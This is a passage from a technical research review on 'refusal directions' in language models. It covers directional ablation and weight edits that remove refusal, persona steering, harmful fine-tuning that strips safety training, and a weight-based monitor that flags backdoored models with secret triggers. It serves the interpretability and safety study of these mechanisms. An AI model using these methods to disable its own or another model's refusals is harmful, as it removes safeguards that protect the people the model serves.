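| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3, 89.3 | 73.8, 90.1 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2, 84.1 | 33.5, 68.3 | +36.9 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7, 73.6 | 32.8, 28.5 | −1.2 |
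| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | 72.1, 88.5 | 20.6, 54.6 | +17.3 |

These rates are far above the 1% that Arditi and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, but the experiments are not directly comparable. Young's difference-in-means edit leaves the embedding matrix unchanged. An automated search chose how to apply the edit, with a fixed budget and a limit on how much the model's answers to harmless prompts could change. Edited versions of Qwen 3.8 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B published by others refused only about 1% of the same prompts, so Young treats his figures as upper limits on the refusal that survives.

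The random seed used in the search also affects the results. When Young repeated the search for the smallest pair with a different seed, remaining refusal typically changed by about nine points, and once by 25. Only the OLMo increase is clearly larger than that variation. Three of the other newer models also refused more than their predecessors before editing, so they had more refusal to remove. In the Gemma pair, the whole increase came from a set of malicious-code prompts that Young compiled himself. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma kept about seven points less refusal than the older one.

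The evidence suggests that Olmo 3.1 resists the edit but that newer models as a group do not. Olmo 3.1 refused about as often as OLMo 2 before editing but far more often afterwards, both on the public prompts and, by a smaller margin, on the code prompts. The leak through output normalization, which affects both models, explains little of this difference. When Young corrected one of the editing methods for the leak, the gap under that method shrank only from 61 to 57 points. He mentions more varied refusal wording as a possible cause but did not measure its effect.

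### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so whether it refuses can be settled at many more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) studied four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated up to five chains of thought, and then up to five answers from each chain. Fixing the chain made the outcome, refusing or answering, much more uniform in all four models, and left almost no variation in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The outcome therefore depends on the chain as well as the prompt.

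In a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model refused or complied. For one prompt, the researchers started the chain with one of two sentences that meant nearly the same thing and let the model continue 15 times from each. Compliance averaged 0.98 after one sentence and 0.00 after the other, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

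They then computed two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the chain of thought. For both, they compared prompts the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, so the directions depend on the model's behavior rather than someone else's division of prompts into harmful and harmless. On 487 further prompts, ablating the chain-of-thought direction reduced the refusal rate from 93.4% to 3.5% in gpt-oss-20b and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3 8B.

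Those prompts include many borderline cases. On 24 prompts that all four models always refused, the average compliance score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. The chain-of-thought direction worked better in the Llama model, and the end-of-prompt direction worked better in the other three. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction left about 40% of gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought unfinished and turned some of its output into endless loops or gibberish. General reasoning scores also usually fell. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction captures refusal less cleanly in these models than in chat models that answer immediately.

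The two directions also generally had low cosine similarity (the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular). The researchers take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models.

### One direction or several?

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions in ordinary chat models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), they searched for directions that control refusal using gradient descent instead of a difference in means. According to Young's summary, they found concept cones of more than one dimension. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with coefficients that are zero or positive, so a refusal cone is a range of directions that control refusal. They also found that perpendicular directions need not be independent, because intervening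 on one can change the effect of another.

Young reports that Joad and colleagues (2026) also found several geometrically distinct directions, but steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

The difference in means may measure harmfulness as well as refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that models encode the two separately. If so, comparing harmful with harmless prompts would mix them, because a chat model normally represents a request as harmful and refuses it at the same time. Results with adversarial suffixes fit this account. The suffixes sharply reduced the component along r in Qwen 1.8B, but Arditi and colleagues note that earlier work had found a representation of harmfulness that such suffixes barely changed. A model might therefore still represent a request as harmful while the signal to refuse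 is weak.

The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Young cites work by Petrov in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones yielded no direction that controlled refusal. If that result holds generally, the usual difference in means may depend partly on the two sets of prompts covering different topics.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for the persona a model adopts, using prompts that instruct it to be compliant and prompts that instruct it to be the opposite. Adding this direction to Llama 3.1 8B reduced refusal of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. The cosine similarity between the added vector and r was only −0.18, so the vector did not simply cancel r. Adding r back at an early layer did not restore refusal, but adding it at late layers restored up to 65.5%. Zhong and Li infer that the model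 still forms the refusal signal, and that its persona determines whether the signal affects the answer.

The main control is less convincing than it looks, because it projected out the persona direction at the layer where that direction had just been added, which deleted the addition almost immediately. This brought refusal back to 96.8%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 1.6%. Projecting out the persona direction two layers later, after other parts of the model had processed the altered stream, brought refusal back to 85.9%. This result is better evidence that later layers respond to the persona direction.

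The same experiment shows why it helps to sort answers into more than two categories. Of the Llama model's answers with the added persona, 42.2% bypassed refusal and 56.2% were degenerate, a category that Zhong and Li use for incoherent or only partly harmful output. A common score for harmful answers averaged 0.07 out of 1, so the model would have looked safe on that score alone, even though it had almost stopped refusing.

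### Why many directions need not mean many removals

It might seem that if five directions control refusal, an edit has to remove five. That doesn't follow, as a toy model with three coordinates shows. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation exceeds 2. A harmless prompt gives (0, 0, 0) and a harmful one gives (5, 0, 0). Now take two unit vectors that differ from the first axis and from each other:

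s₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and s₂ = (0.8, 0, 0.6)

Adding 5s₁ to the harmless activation gives (4, 3, 0), and the model refuses. Ablating s₁ from the harmful activation gives (1.8, −2.4, 0), and the model complies. The same happens with s₂, so both vectors pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency. Every unit vector in the cone between them also passes. A researcher searching for directions that control refusal would therefore find a two-dimensional cone, even though refusal in this model depends on a single coordinate. Removing the direction (1, 0, 0) would disable it.

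Real refusal cones may have a different cause. The example shows only that finding a cone is not enough to determine how many directions an edit has to remove.

An edit may not need to remove every direction involved in refusal, even if the directions have different functions. If refusal requires a signal that a request is harmful, another that prompts a refusal, and a persona that allows refusal, then removing any one of them is enough. An edit has to remove more than one direction only when each can produce refusal without the others. Llama 2 seems to fit this second case when given its system prompt, because something other than r brought much of the refusal back.

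Young's comparison gives mixed evidence on whether removing more directions reduces refusal further. Olmo 3.1 32B still refused 41.7% of harmful prompts after a method that removes several directions, compared with 65.0% and 68.3% after two methods that remove one. Qwen 3.8 27B refused 38.0% after the multi-direction method but only 14.0% after the better of the two single-direction methods. The methods also differ in how they estimate directions and adjust the weights, so we cannot tell from these figures how many dimensions refusal occupies in either model.

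## How does refusal training produce a single direction?

No term in the training loss specifies a direction in the residual stream. Labunets proposes in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that the refusal direction comes from the few words that begin most refusals.

Labunets tested this on OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small model with 16 layers and 2,048 coordinates in its residual stream. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a copy of the model after each training stage. Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, describes the safety training as limited, but refusals were not rare in the data. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, *OLMo-Detect* lists 110,983 safety examples among 939,344 supervised prompts, or about 12%. The 1-billion-parameter model used a slightly filtered version of that mixture.

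### The push from the first word

Take a refusal that begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry". Let h be the vector that the unembedding reads just before the answer starts. The unembedding matrix, here called W, has one column for each token k in the vocabulary. This column is the token's output vector wₖ, and the token's score is oₖ = wₖᵀh, plus a constant in some models. The model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The loss on the refusal's first token is therefore

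ℓ = −log p(ref) = −o(ref) + log Σₖ exp(oₖ)

To see how training would like h to change, we differentiate with respect to h. The first term gives −w(ref). The second gives the sum of all output vectors, each weighted by its token's current probability, which is Wp. The gradient is

g = −w(ref) + Wp

Training steps against the gradient, so it pushes h in the direction w(ref) − Wp. This is towards the refusal word's output vector and away from the average output vector of all words, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

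w(ref) is identical for every harmful prompt whose refusal starts with the same word, while Wp varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the output vectors are (2, 0, 0) for "I", (0, 0, 2) for "Sure" and (0, 0, −2) for "Here". For one harmful prompt, the model gives "Sure" probability 0.8 and "Here" 0.2, so Wp = (0, 0, 1.2). For another, the probabilities are reversed, so Wp = (0, 0, −1.2). If both refusals begin with "I", the two pushes, w(ref) − Wp, are (2, 0, −1.2) and (2, 0, 1.2). Their third components cancel when averaged, leaving (2, 0, 0), the output vector of "I".

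If the second refusal instead begins with "Sorry", whose output vector is (0, 2, 0), its push becomes (0, 2, 1.2), and the cosine similarity between the two pushes falls from 0.47 to −0.26.

The argument depends on Wp not cancelling w(ref), but it increasingly does as training proceeds. The gradient also equals 1 − p(ref) times the difference between the average output vector of all other tokens and w(ref). Once the model assigns "I" a probability of 0.99, the push is therefore small, although it still points from the alternatives towards "I".

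Labunets computes the loss on the first token only, which may capture much of the training signal. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a pretrained model given the opening of a refusal already assigns high probability to the rest, so the later tokens contribute only small gradients. Labunets acknowledges that these tokens could still add other directions.

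If a reasoning model opens every answer with a chain of reasoning, the first token need not differ between a refusal and a helpful answer, and the derivation then gives no particular push towards refusal at that position. This might be why Nguyen and colleagues found that training on written-out reasoning produced the direction furthest from the others. In their Llama and Qwen models, the difference in means relative to the size of the activations also grew only gradually through the layers after that kind of training, whereas it peaked and then declined after supervised tuning or preference optimization. Neither study tested this explanation.

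### From the gradient to a change in activations

Training can move an activation only by changing weights. In the simplest case, h = Vt, where V is a single matrix and t is its input. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, the gradient with respect to V is gtᵀ. A training step of size η changes V by −ηgtᵀ, which has rank one, and this changes h by −η‖t‖²g, exactly against the gradient. Repeated steps on refusals with the same first word would add up changes with similar g, which is a reason to look for the refusal direction r among the singular vectors of real weight differences.

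In a whole transformer, h depends on every weight in the layers before it. The Jacobian J records how much each coordinate of h changes when each weight changes slightly. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀg, so a small step changes the activation by approximately

Δh ≈ −ηJJᵀg

The matrix JJᵀ can stretch and rotate the push, and it differs between prompts because the model processes each one differently. Two prompts with the same push at the last layer may therefore change differently, and the shared direction could disappear as the push is carried back to the middle layers, where ablation works best.

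Labunets measured these changes. For each harmful prompt, he took one very small training step on the first token of the answer, compared the activation before and after, and then restored the original weights.

Each prompt's change in this procedure comes only from its own example. In real training, a step on prompt i also changes the activation for prompt j, by about −ηJⱼJᵢᵀgᵢ. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes the spread of refusal to such influence between similar prompts. It fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that refusal became more probable early in training, even for benign prompts. The procedure leaves out this influence, as well as batching and optimizer momentum.

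### What stable rank measures

To compare many pushes at once, we can stack them as the rows of a matrix and compute its stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of all squared singular values) divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is near 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest. The toy weight difference, with singular values 7.67 and 0.39, has rank two but a stable rank of about 1.003.

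Labunets proves a lemma about the opening words themselves. Let E have one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token, with a 1 marking the first token of each refusal and zeros elsewhere. Then

stable rank of E = N / (count of the most common first token)

where N is the number of refusals. The proof is short. No row contains two 1s, so the columns of E are perpendicular to one another. The singular values are therefore the lengths of the columns, and a column with c ones has length √c. The largest squared singular value is thus the largest count, and the squared Frobenius norm is the total number of 1s, which is N.

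Eighty refusals that all begin with the same word have a stable rank of 80/80 = 1. With four equally common first words, each occurs 20 times and the stable rank is 80/20 = 4. If one word opens 60 of the 80 refusals, the stable rank is 80/60 ≈ 1.33 however the other 20 begin, although the ordinary rank would rise to 21 if those 20 all began with different words. A few unusual refusals therefore raise the stable rank only slightly as long as one opening dominates.

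The lemma covers only the targets. The last-layer gradients are the rows of (P − E)Wᵀ, where each row of P holds the model's predictions for one prompt. Both P and W can distort the pattern. For example, if "I" and "Sorry" had nearly the same output vector, switching the target from one to the other would barely change the gradients.

To measure the distortion, Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model itself refused with replies beginning with "I". He paired them with short refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 different openings and computed the gradients without training the model. The gradients' stable rank rose overall with the number of openings. At the last layer it soon leveled off because the predictions in P stayed the same, but at layer 7 it was about 2.3 times as high as at the last layer.

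Labunets also proves that if a single matrix maps all the later-layer gradients to the earlier-layer ones, their stable rank can change by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. With κ = 10, the bound allows a hundredfold change, so it constrains little unless κ is small. The single-matrix assumption also doesn't hold in a real transformer, which has a different Jacobian for each prompt. The measured ratios, which were between 1.9 and 2.5 in all nine settings, are better evidence that variety in the openings reaches the middle layers.

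### Do training steps resemble the refusal direction?

If steps like these created the refusal direction, the activation changes they cause should look like the activations that researchers use to find it. Labunets compares two matrices, each with one row per harmful prompt. The refusal residuals are the activations on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless ones, so their average is the difference in means d. The update matrix holds the changes from the single training steps, with their signs reversed to match the gradient. He predicts that:

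- the averages of the two matrices point in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1 (because of the reversed sign)
- once the averages are subtracted, the main directions in which the rows vary span similar subspaces
- the two matrices have similar stable ranks

He tested this on seven sets of 60 prompts. The average directions had the predicted sign, mainly at layer 7 and only partly at the last layer. Steps towards the model's own refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards the answers it gave under ablation moved them the other way.

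Steps towards random English words also moved activations away from refusal, and the gradient formula suggests why. A model that already refuses puts most of its probability on "I", so Wp is close to w(ref), and the push towards a random word k is roughly wₖ − w(ref). Over many random words the wₖ terms largely average out, leaving a push away from the refusal word.

This control also points to a weakness in the test, which is that the steps start from the finished Instruct model, where r already controls refusal. Any step that makes refusal more probable there is likely to move activations along r, whatever created r. Taking the same steps from the base model, or partway through supervised training, would give better evidence of r's origin. The training data doesn't establish the origin either. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, found that directions computed from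 the refusal data of Tülu 3, another Ai2 model, steered more strongly than those from most outside datasets, even in a Llama model not known to have seen that data.

The match is also partial. At layer 7, the leading axis of the updates (their first right singular vector) had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This is far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, but it means that less than a third of the axis's squared length (0.56² ≈ 0.31) lies along the refusal direction. The same axis had a cosine of 0.96 with the average update, so the updates were nearly one-dimensional, along an axis only partly aligned with the refusal direction.

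The result for the subspaces depends on the layer. At the last layer, updates towards refusals overlapped with the refusal residuals more than either control did in every dataset. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on which prompts Labunets used than on whether the target was a refusal, an ablated answer or random words. Most of the overlap that remains in the middle layers after subtracting the averages therefore seems to reflect the prompts rather than refusal training.

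Both matrices had similar stable ranks, about 1 to 3, although 60 rows would allow values up to 60. A low value for the refusal residuals is less surprising than it sounds, because Labunets does not subtract their average before computing it. If all harmful prompts share an offset of length 5 from the harmless mean, and their individual deviations have an average squared length of 10, spread over many directions, the stable rank is about (25 + 10)/25 = 1.4. Any two groups of prompts whose averages lie far apart relative to the spread within the groups would give a similarly low stable rank.

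### When the direction appears

Labunets also looked for the direction in the released copies of the model. With 60 harmful prompts, he estimated a difference in means at each stage and ablated it. The base model refused little, and ablation had almost no effect. After supervised training, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablating the new direction reduced refusal. The reduction was considerably larger after preference optimization and remained larger through the reinforcement learning stages.

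The direction changed little after supervised training. The vectors from that stage onwards were all closely aligned with the one in the final model, but the amount of refusal lost by removing the direction did change. More safety training is an unlikely cause. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes preference data in which GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and a reinforcement stage that used mathematics and prompts with checkable constraints. The 1B model's average score on a set of safety tests fell from 93.2 after supervised training to 89.9 after preference training and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. The stages differ in data, objective and number of steps, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause.

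An earlier study found a similar pattern in larger models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with two chat models built on it, the supervised version of Tülu 3 and Meta's Instruct model. They counted how many answers to 100 harmful prompts began with a refusal phrase, using each model's own direction. The last two columns show the results of ablating a direction from a different model.

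| Model | Before ablation | Own direction ablated | Supervised model's direction ablated | Base model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| Supervised (Tülu 3) | 99% | 79% | – | 99% |
| Instruct (Meta) | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |

OLMo 2 follows the Tülu 3 recipe, so their supervised stages are closely related. But Meta trained its Instruct model separately, so the last two rows are not successive stages of one model.

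Adding the supervised model's direction made that model refuse every harmless prompt, but ablating it left most refusal in place. This would happen if the model had a second route to refusal. Later training might weaken that route and make the model more dependent on r, which would also explain the larger effects in OLMo. Neither study tested this, and a poor choice of direction in the supervised model could give the same result.

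### Base models that already refuse

Some base models already have a refusal direction, although the OLMo result might suggest that refusal training creates it from nothing. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. The models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the refusal direction from the base model nearly eliminated its refusals, and directions taken from the chat models worked in the base models too. In LLaMA 1 7B, ablation did not remove the base model's refusals.

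LLaMA 1's pretraining data dates from before the release of ChatGPT, and its refusals, often short claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help, may come from ordinary human writing. The two newer models' pretraining data may include ChatGPT transcripts, and perhaps synthetic instruction data. If so, those base models had already trained on refusals with familiar openings. The gradient −w(ref) + Wp is the same whether a refusal comes from a safety dataset or a web page, so the first-word account is compatible with a direction that starts to form during pretraining.

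The results also depend on how researchers look for refusal. Kissane and colleagues had to adapt the prompt format to get sensible answers from some base models, and Labunets notes that the OLMo base model may have refusal mechanisms that the difference in means does not detect.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found refusal in base models, using neurons instead of directions. The study searched three base models for small sets of MLP neurons that support refusal. The intact models refused 16–48% of harmful prompts in one test set. Switching off the chosen neurons, less than 1% of the total, reduced this to zero. On a second test set, the share of harmful requests the models carried out rose from 33–48% to 88–91%, far more than after switching off random neurons.

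Because the search chose neurons partly to make the rest of the model comply, its success is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on those neurons. Two independent searches on the same model also shared only about 26% of their neurons. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search during safety training, each time starting from the previous set, the overlap between successive sets fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. Training may gradually move refusal to other neurons, but some of the drift may come from the search, since many different sets work equally well at any one checkpoint.

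### Varying the opening words

If the first-word account is right, refusals with more varied openings should produce less concentrated activations, and removing one direction should have less effect. Labunets first checked this without any training, by selecting groups of 80 prompts from a safety dataset so that the dataset's written refusals to each group had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. In groups with more varied first tokens, the refusal residuals had higher stable rank and ablation reduced refusal slightly less. But the prompts also differed between groups, and greater variety among them could explain at least part of the result. The model's own refusals also varied much less in their openings than those in the dataset.

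In a second experiment, Labunets trained the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it had previously answered. He used the same questions in every run but varied the number of different first words in the refusals (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16), with each word used about equally often. By the lemma, 40 targets with 8 equally common first words have a stable rank of 8. With 16 first words, at least one must occur three or more times, so the stable rank is at most 40/3 ≈ 13.3. To compare models that refused about equally often, he used the first checkpoint in each run at which the refusal rate reached 60%.

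More openings led to refusal residuals of higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and later layers. Ablating the difference in means also removed less refusal when there were more openings. Because only the openings differed by design, this is the best evidence that they affect how concentrated refusal becomes.

In the two runs that Labunets followed step by step, ablation worked best for a short period around when refusal first became common, and less well afterwards. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. If he measured these rates on the 40 training prompts, the difference between the two drops is seven prompts.

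The fine-tuning also started from a model that already had a refusal direction, so the experiment doesn't recreate the original safety training. It tests how varied openings shape additional refusals, which may partly reuse that direction. All the results come from one English-language model with 1 billion parameters. Labunets ablated activations rather than editing weights. OLMo 2 normalizes the output of each block, so the weight edit could leave a different amount of refusal.

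Labunets tested each ablation on the same prompts he had used to estimate the direction. This favors the attacker, which makes ablation's weaker results with varied openings more notable, but it leaves open whether the directions would work on new prompts. He also removed only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusal over two or three directions, an attacker might remove all of them, and Labunets thinks varied openings alone are unlikely to be a complete defense.

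## Does the edit undo the weight change that safety training made?

If repeated training steps push activations along the refusal direction r, as Labunets proposes, the total weight difference ΔW might also lie mostly along r. Removing r would then nearly restore the weights from before safety training. The studies described below did not measure this directly for safety training, but their indirect evidence suggests that the edit matches a reversal of ΔW loosely at best.

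### Two different subtractions

Let W₀ be a writer before safety training and W = W₀ + ΔW the same matrix afterwards. Subtracting ΔW would undo the training exactly. The edit subtracts r rᵀW instead. The edited matrix W′ then differs from the original by

W′ − W₀ = (ΔW − r rᵀΔW) − r rᵀW₀

The bracket holds everything that training wrote in directions perpendicular to r, which the edit leaves in place. The last term is what the matrix already wrote along r before safety training, which the edit deletes. The columns of the bracket are perpendicular to those of the last term, so the squared norms add up:

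‖W′ − W₀‖² = ‖ΔW‖² − ‖rᵀΔW‖² + ‖rᵀW₀‖²

Before the edit, the squared distance from W₀ was ‖ΔW‖². The edit therefore brings the matrix closer to W₀ only if ΔW has a larger component along r than W₀ does.

The toy writer from the first section started as the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training added a change ΔW with rows (3, 3) and (4, 4), all of it along r = (0.6, 0.8). The edit reduces the squared distance to the original matrix from 50 to 1. If training had added only a tenth as much, the edit would have moved the matrix further from the original, raising the squared distance from 0.5 to 1, even though all of ΔW would still lie along r.

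If r is an average direction for W₀ in a stream with 4,096 coordinates, and all of ΔW lies along r, the edit brings the matrix closer to W₀ only when ΔW is larger than the 1.6% of W₀ calculated earlier. If only part of ΔW lies along r, ΔW has to be larger still.

### What would measure the match?

The most direct measure is the share of ΔW's output that lies along r:

share = ‖rᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

A share of 1 means that training changed only what the matrix writes along r.

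A second measure is the angle between r and ΔW's leading left singular vector u₁, the output direction in which training changed the matrix most. It is related to the share, which is an average of the squared cosines between r and all the left singular vectors, weighted by their squared singular values. But the angle can be zero even when the share is small. Suppose u₁ equals r and has singular value 1, while 99 other components have singular value 0.9. The angle is then zero, but the share is only about 1.2%. That is about 50 times the 0.024% that a random direction would get on average in 4,096 dimensions, but almost all of ΔW is still in directions other than r.

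Both measures treat all inputs alike. A matrix might write along r only for the inputs that harmful prompts produce, so even a small share of ΔW along r could have a large effect on refusal. A researcher would check for this by also computing rᵀΔWt for the inputs t that those prompts produce.

These measures apply to writers. The output of a reader, such as the first matrix of an MLP, isn't in the residual stream, so it can't be compared with r. Instead, r can be compared with the right singular vectors of the reader's ΔW, which are the input directions to which its response changed most.

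### Which inputs the weight difference responds to

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of ΔW after safety training. The researchers worked mainly with a transformer of about three million parameters and an artificial language in which each prompt combines operations with a string of symbols. They labelled some combinations unsafe and used supervised tuning, DPO or a form of unlearning to train the model to answer those with a single "null" symbol.

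Their main analysis concerns the first MLP matrix in the last two layers. For an input a, the change in this matrix's output is

ΔWa = σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀa)u₂ + …

Jain and colleagues computed σᵢ(vᵢᵀa) for the 15 leading components. The values were large for unsafe prompts and close to zero for safe ones, so safety training had changed the matrix's output mainly on unsafe prompts and mainly along a few leading directions. Successful jailbreaks produced values like those of safe prompts. Similarly, Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix reduced the activations' component along r.

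The researchers also scaled ΔW by a factor α, giving weights W₀ + αΔW. Setting α to 0 removes ΔW exactly, which the edit only approximates. Raising α from 0 to 1 progressively increased the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. Raising it above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe prompts.

One finding supports the view that the edit closely reverses ΔW. The output directions of ΔW lay mostly outside the space that W₀ wrote to, and much more so than after ordinary fine-tuning. An appendix reports the same for the second MLP matrix, which writes to the residual stream. If r were one of these new directions, W₀ would have written little along it, so the edit would mostly delete what training had added.

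But Jain and colleagues did not compare ΔW with a refusal direction. Their setup also makes concentration likely because every refusal is the same symbol, which is the extreme case of the uniform openings in Labunets's account. In Llama 2 7B, ΔW again wrote mostly outside the earlier matrix's main output directions. But Meta had not released a version with instruction tuning and no safety training, so ΔW there includes every change between the pretrained model and the chat model.

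### Reading behavior from singular vectors

Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a monitoring method based on the idea that the leading singular vectors of ΔW correspond to behaviors that fine-tuning introduced. For two matrices in every layer, the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix, they subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keep the 20 leading left singular vectors of each difference. While the model runs, they compute the cosine between its activations and each vector, and flag any input that produces a cosine outside the range seen on earlier inputs. They don't need examples of the behavior they are looking for.

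They can also ablate a flagged vector from the activations, as directional ablation does with r, but they get the vector from the weights alone.

Most of Zhong and Raghunathan's safety tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in the ordinary traffic used for calibration. The method flagged less than 1% of that ordinary traffic. In one backdoored model, the direction they single out for cleanly separating triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth singular vector of its matrix, so a search limited to u₁ would have missed it.

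They also tested a model that its developers had trained to produce nonsense when asked for harmful content. Subtracting directions derived from the ΔW of that training, and adding a short text to the prompt, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. These directions did control the behavior that the training had added, although some of the increase may come from the added prompt text.

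The results for ordinary chat models are more mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model briefly summarized the conversations with the highest and lowest cosines. The word "refusal" appeared in 1.6% of the summaries for OLMo, 5.4% for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama, while "multilingual" appeared in 47% to 67%. Most of the leading directions in these models' ΔW therefore seem to have little to do with refusal, as expected when safety examples are a small part of the training mixture.

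The counts don't show how many refusal directions a model has. Llama's 5.5% is 67 directions, but they come from 64 matrices, each with its own list of singular vectors. The count would be about 64 if every matrix wrote along the same r, and it could be just as high if the matrices wrote along dozens of unrelated directions. Cosines with r would distinguish these cases, but the study's main text doesn't report any. The summaries also describe only which texts activate a direction, so removing one might not change refusal at all.

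### Fine-tuning that removes refusal

Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusal as thoroughly as the edit does. If refusal were stored along r, we might expect this fine-tuning to work by cancelling what the writers add along r. Lee and colleagues measured how harmful fine-tuning changes the weights of the finished chat model, and found that the change was 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along r as along a random vector.

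This is more than chance but still very little. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, about 0.06% of D lies along r if the upper figure is a ratio of squared norms, or about 0.15% if it is a ratio of plain norms. Either way, more than 99.8% of D lies in other directions. Two changes to the same chat model can therefore both eliminate refusal and have almost nothing in common as matrices.

Most of D may be irrelevant to refusal, of course. An update trained on harmful answers also teaches the model their style and format, and the small part along r might still do much of the work. Lee and colleagues looked for the important part of D by removing its two largest singular components from each matrix:

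repaired W = W − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

This partial version of the exact inverse subtracts only the dominant part of a known weight difference. It leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged, including what the matrix wrote in the same directions before safety training.

After short fine-tunes that changed only the attention matrices, the repair restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% in four models. In three of them, removing only the largest component was nearly enough. Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 26%, but this control also removed less of the update, so it doesn't show that the choice of directions matters. On two other sets of harmful prompts, the repaired models refused about 81% of requests, compared with 88% and 94% for the original models.

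In Llama 3.1 8B, the repair's success depended heavily on which matrices the fine-tuning had changed and how long it had run. The repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after short attention-only training, 74% when the fine-tuning also changed the MLP matrices, and 35% after longer training. The table shows averages over three runs for fine-tuning that changed both the attention and MLP matrices.

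| Passes through the data | Norm of D | Share of D in its top two components | Refusal after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 55% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 59% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 60% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 61% | 34% |

Longer training made the update slightly more concentrated, yet the repair worked less well, probably because D as a whole grew. The part left after removing the top two components roughly tripled in norm between one training pass and eight, and by then it was enough to suppress most refusal on its own. When Lee and colleagues trained the model so that D spread almost evenly over its 16 available components, removing the top two restored no refusal. An update can therefore remove refusal without having a dominant direction that an edit could target.

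Another of their tests used the ΔW from alignment training, computed as the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's chat and base weights. They filtered D so that it kept mainly the output directions in which ΔW was strongest. With this filtered update, refusal returned to between 80% and 96% against ordinary fine-tunes. If harmful fine-tuning worked by reversing the main changes from alignment training, the filtered update should still have done most of the damage. Shrinking all of D to the same size restored refusal to only 28% to 78%, so the part of D in alignment's main output directions did less harm for its size than the rest. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse alignment training, at least in this model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning, argues more generally that safety doesn't occupy a separate subspace of the weights.

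A model can still come to behave like its base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with a copy of the chat version fine-tuned on insecure code. The base model and the fine-tuned copy gave similar probabilities to the words of a harmful answer, while the chat model gave them much lower probabilities. Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning eroded earlier alignment and let the base model's behavior return. But similar output probabilities are weak evidence about the weights, because D can cancel the effects of ΔW without resembling −ΔW.

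### What base models can already tell apart

The edit also deletes any output along the refusal direction r that the matrices writing to the residual stream produced before safety training. How much this matters depends on whether the base model already distinguished harmful from harmless requests.

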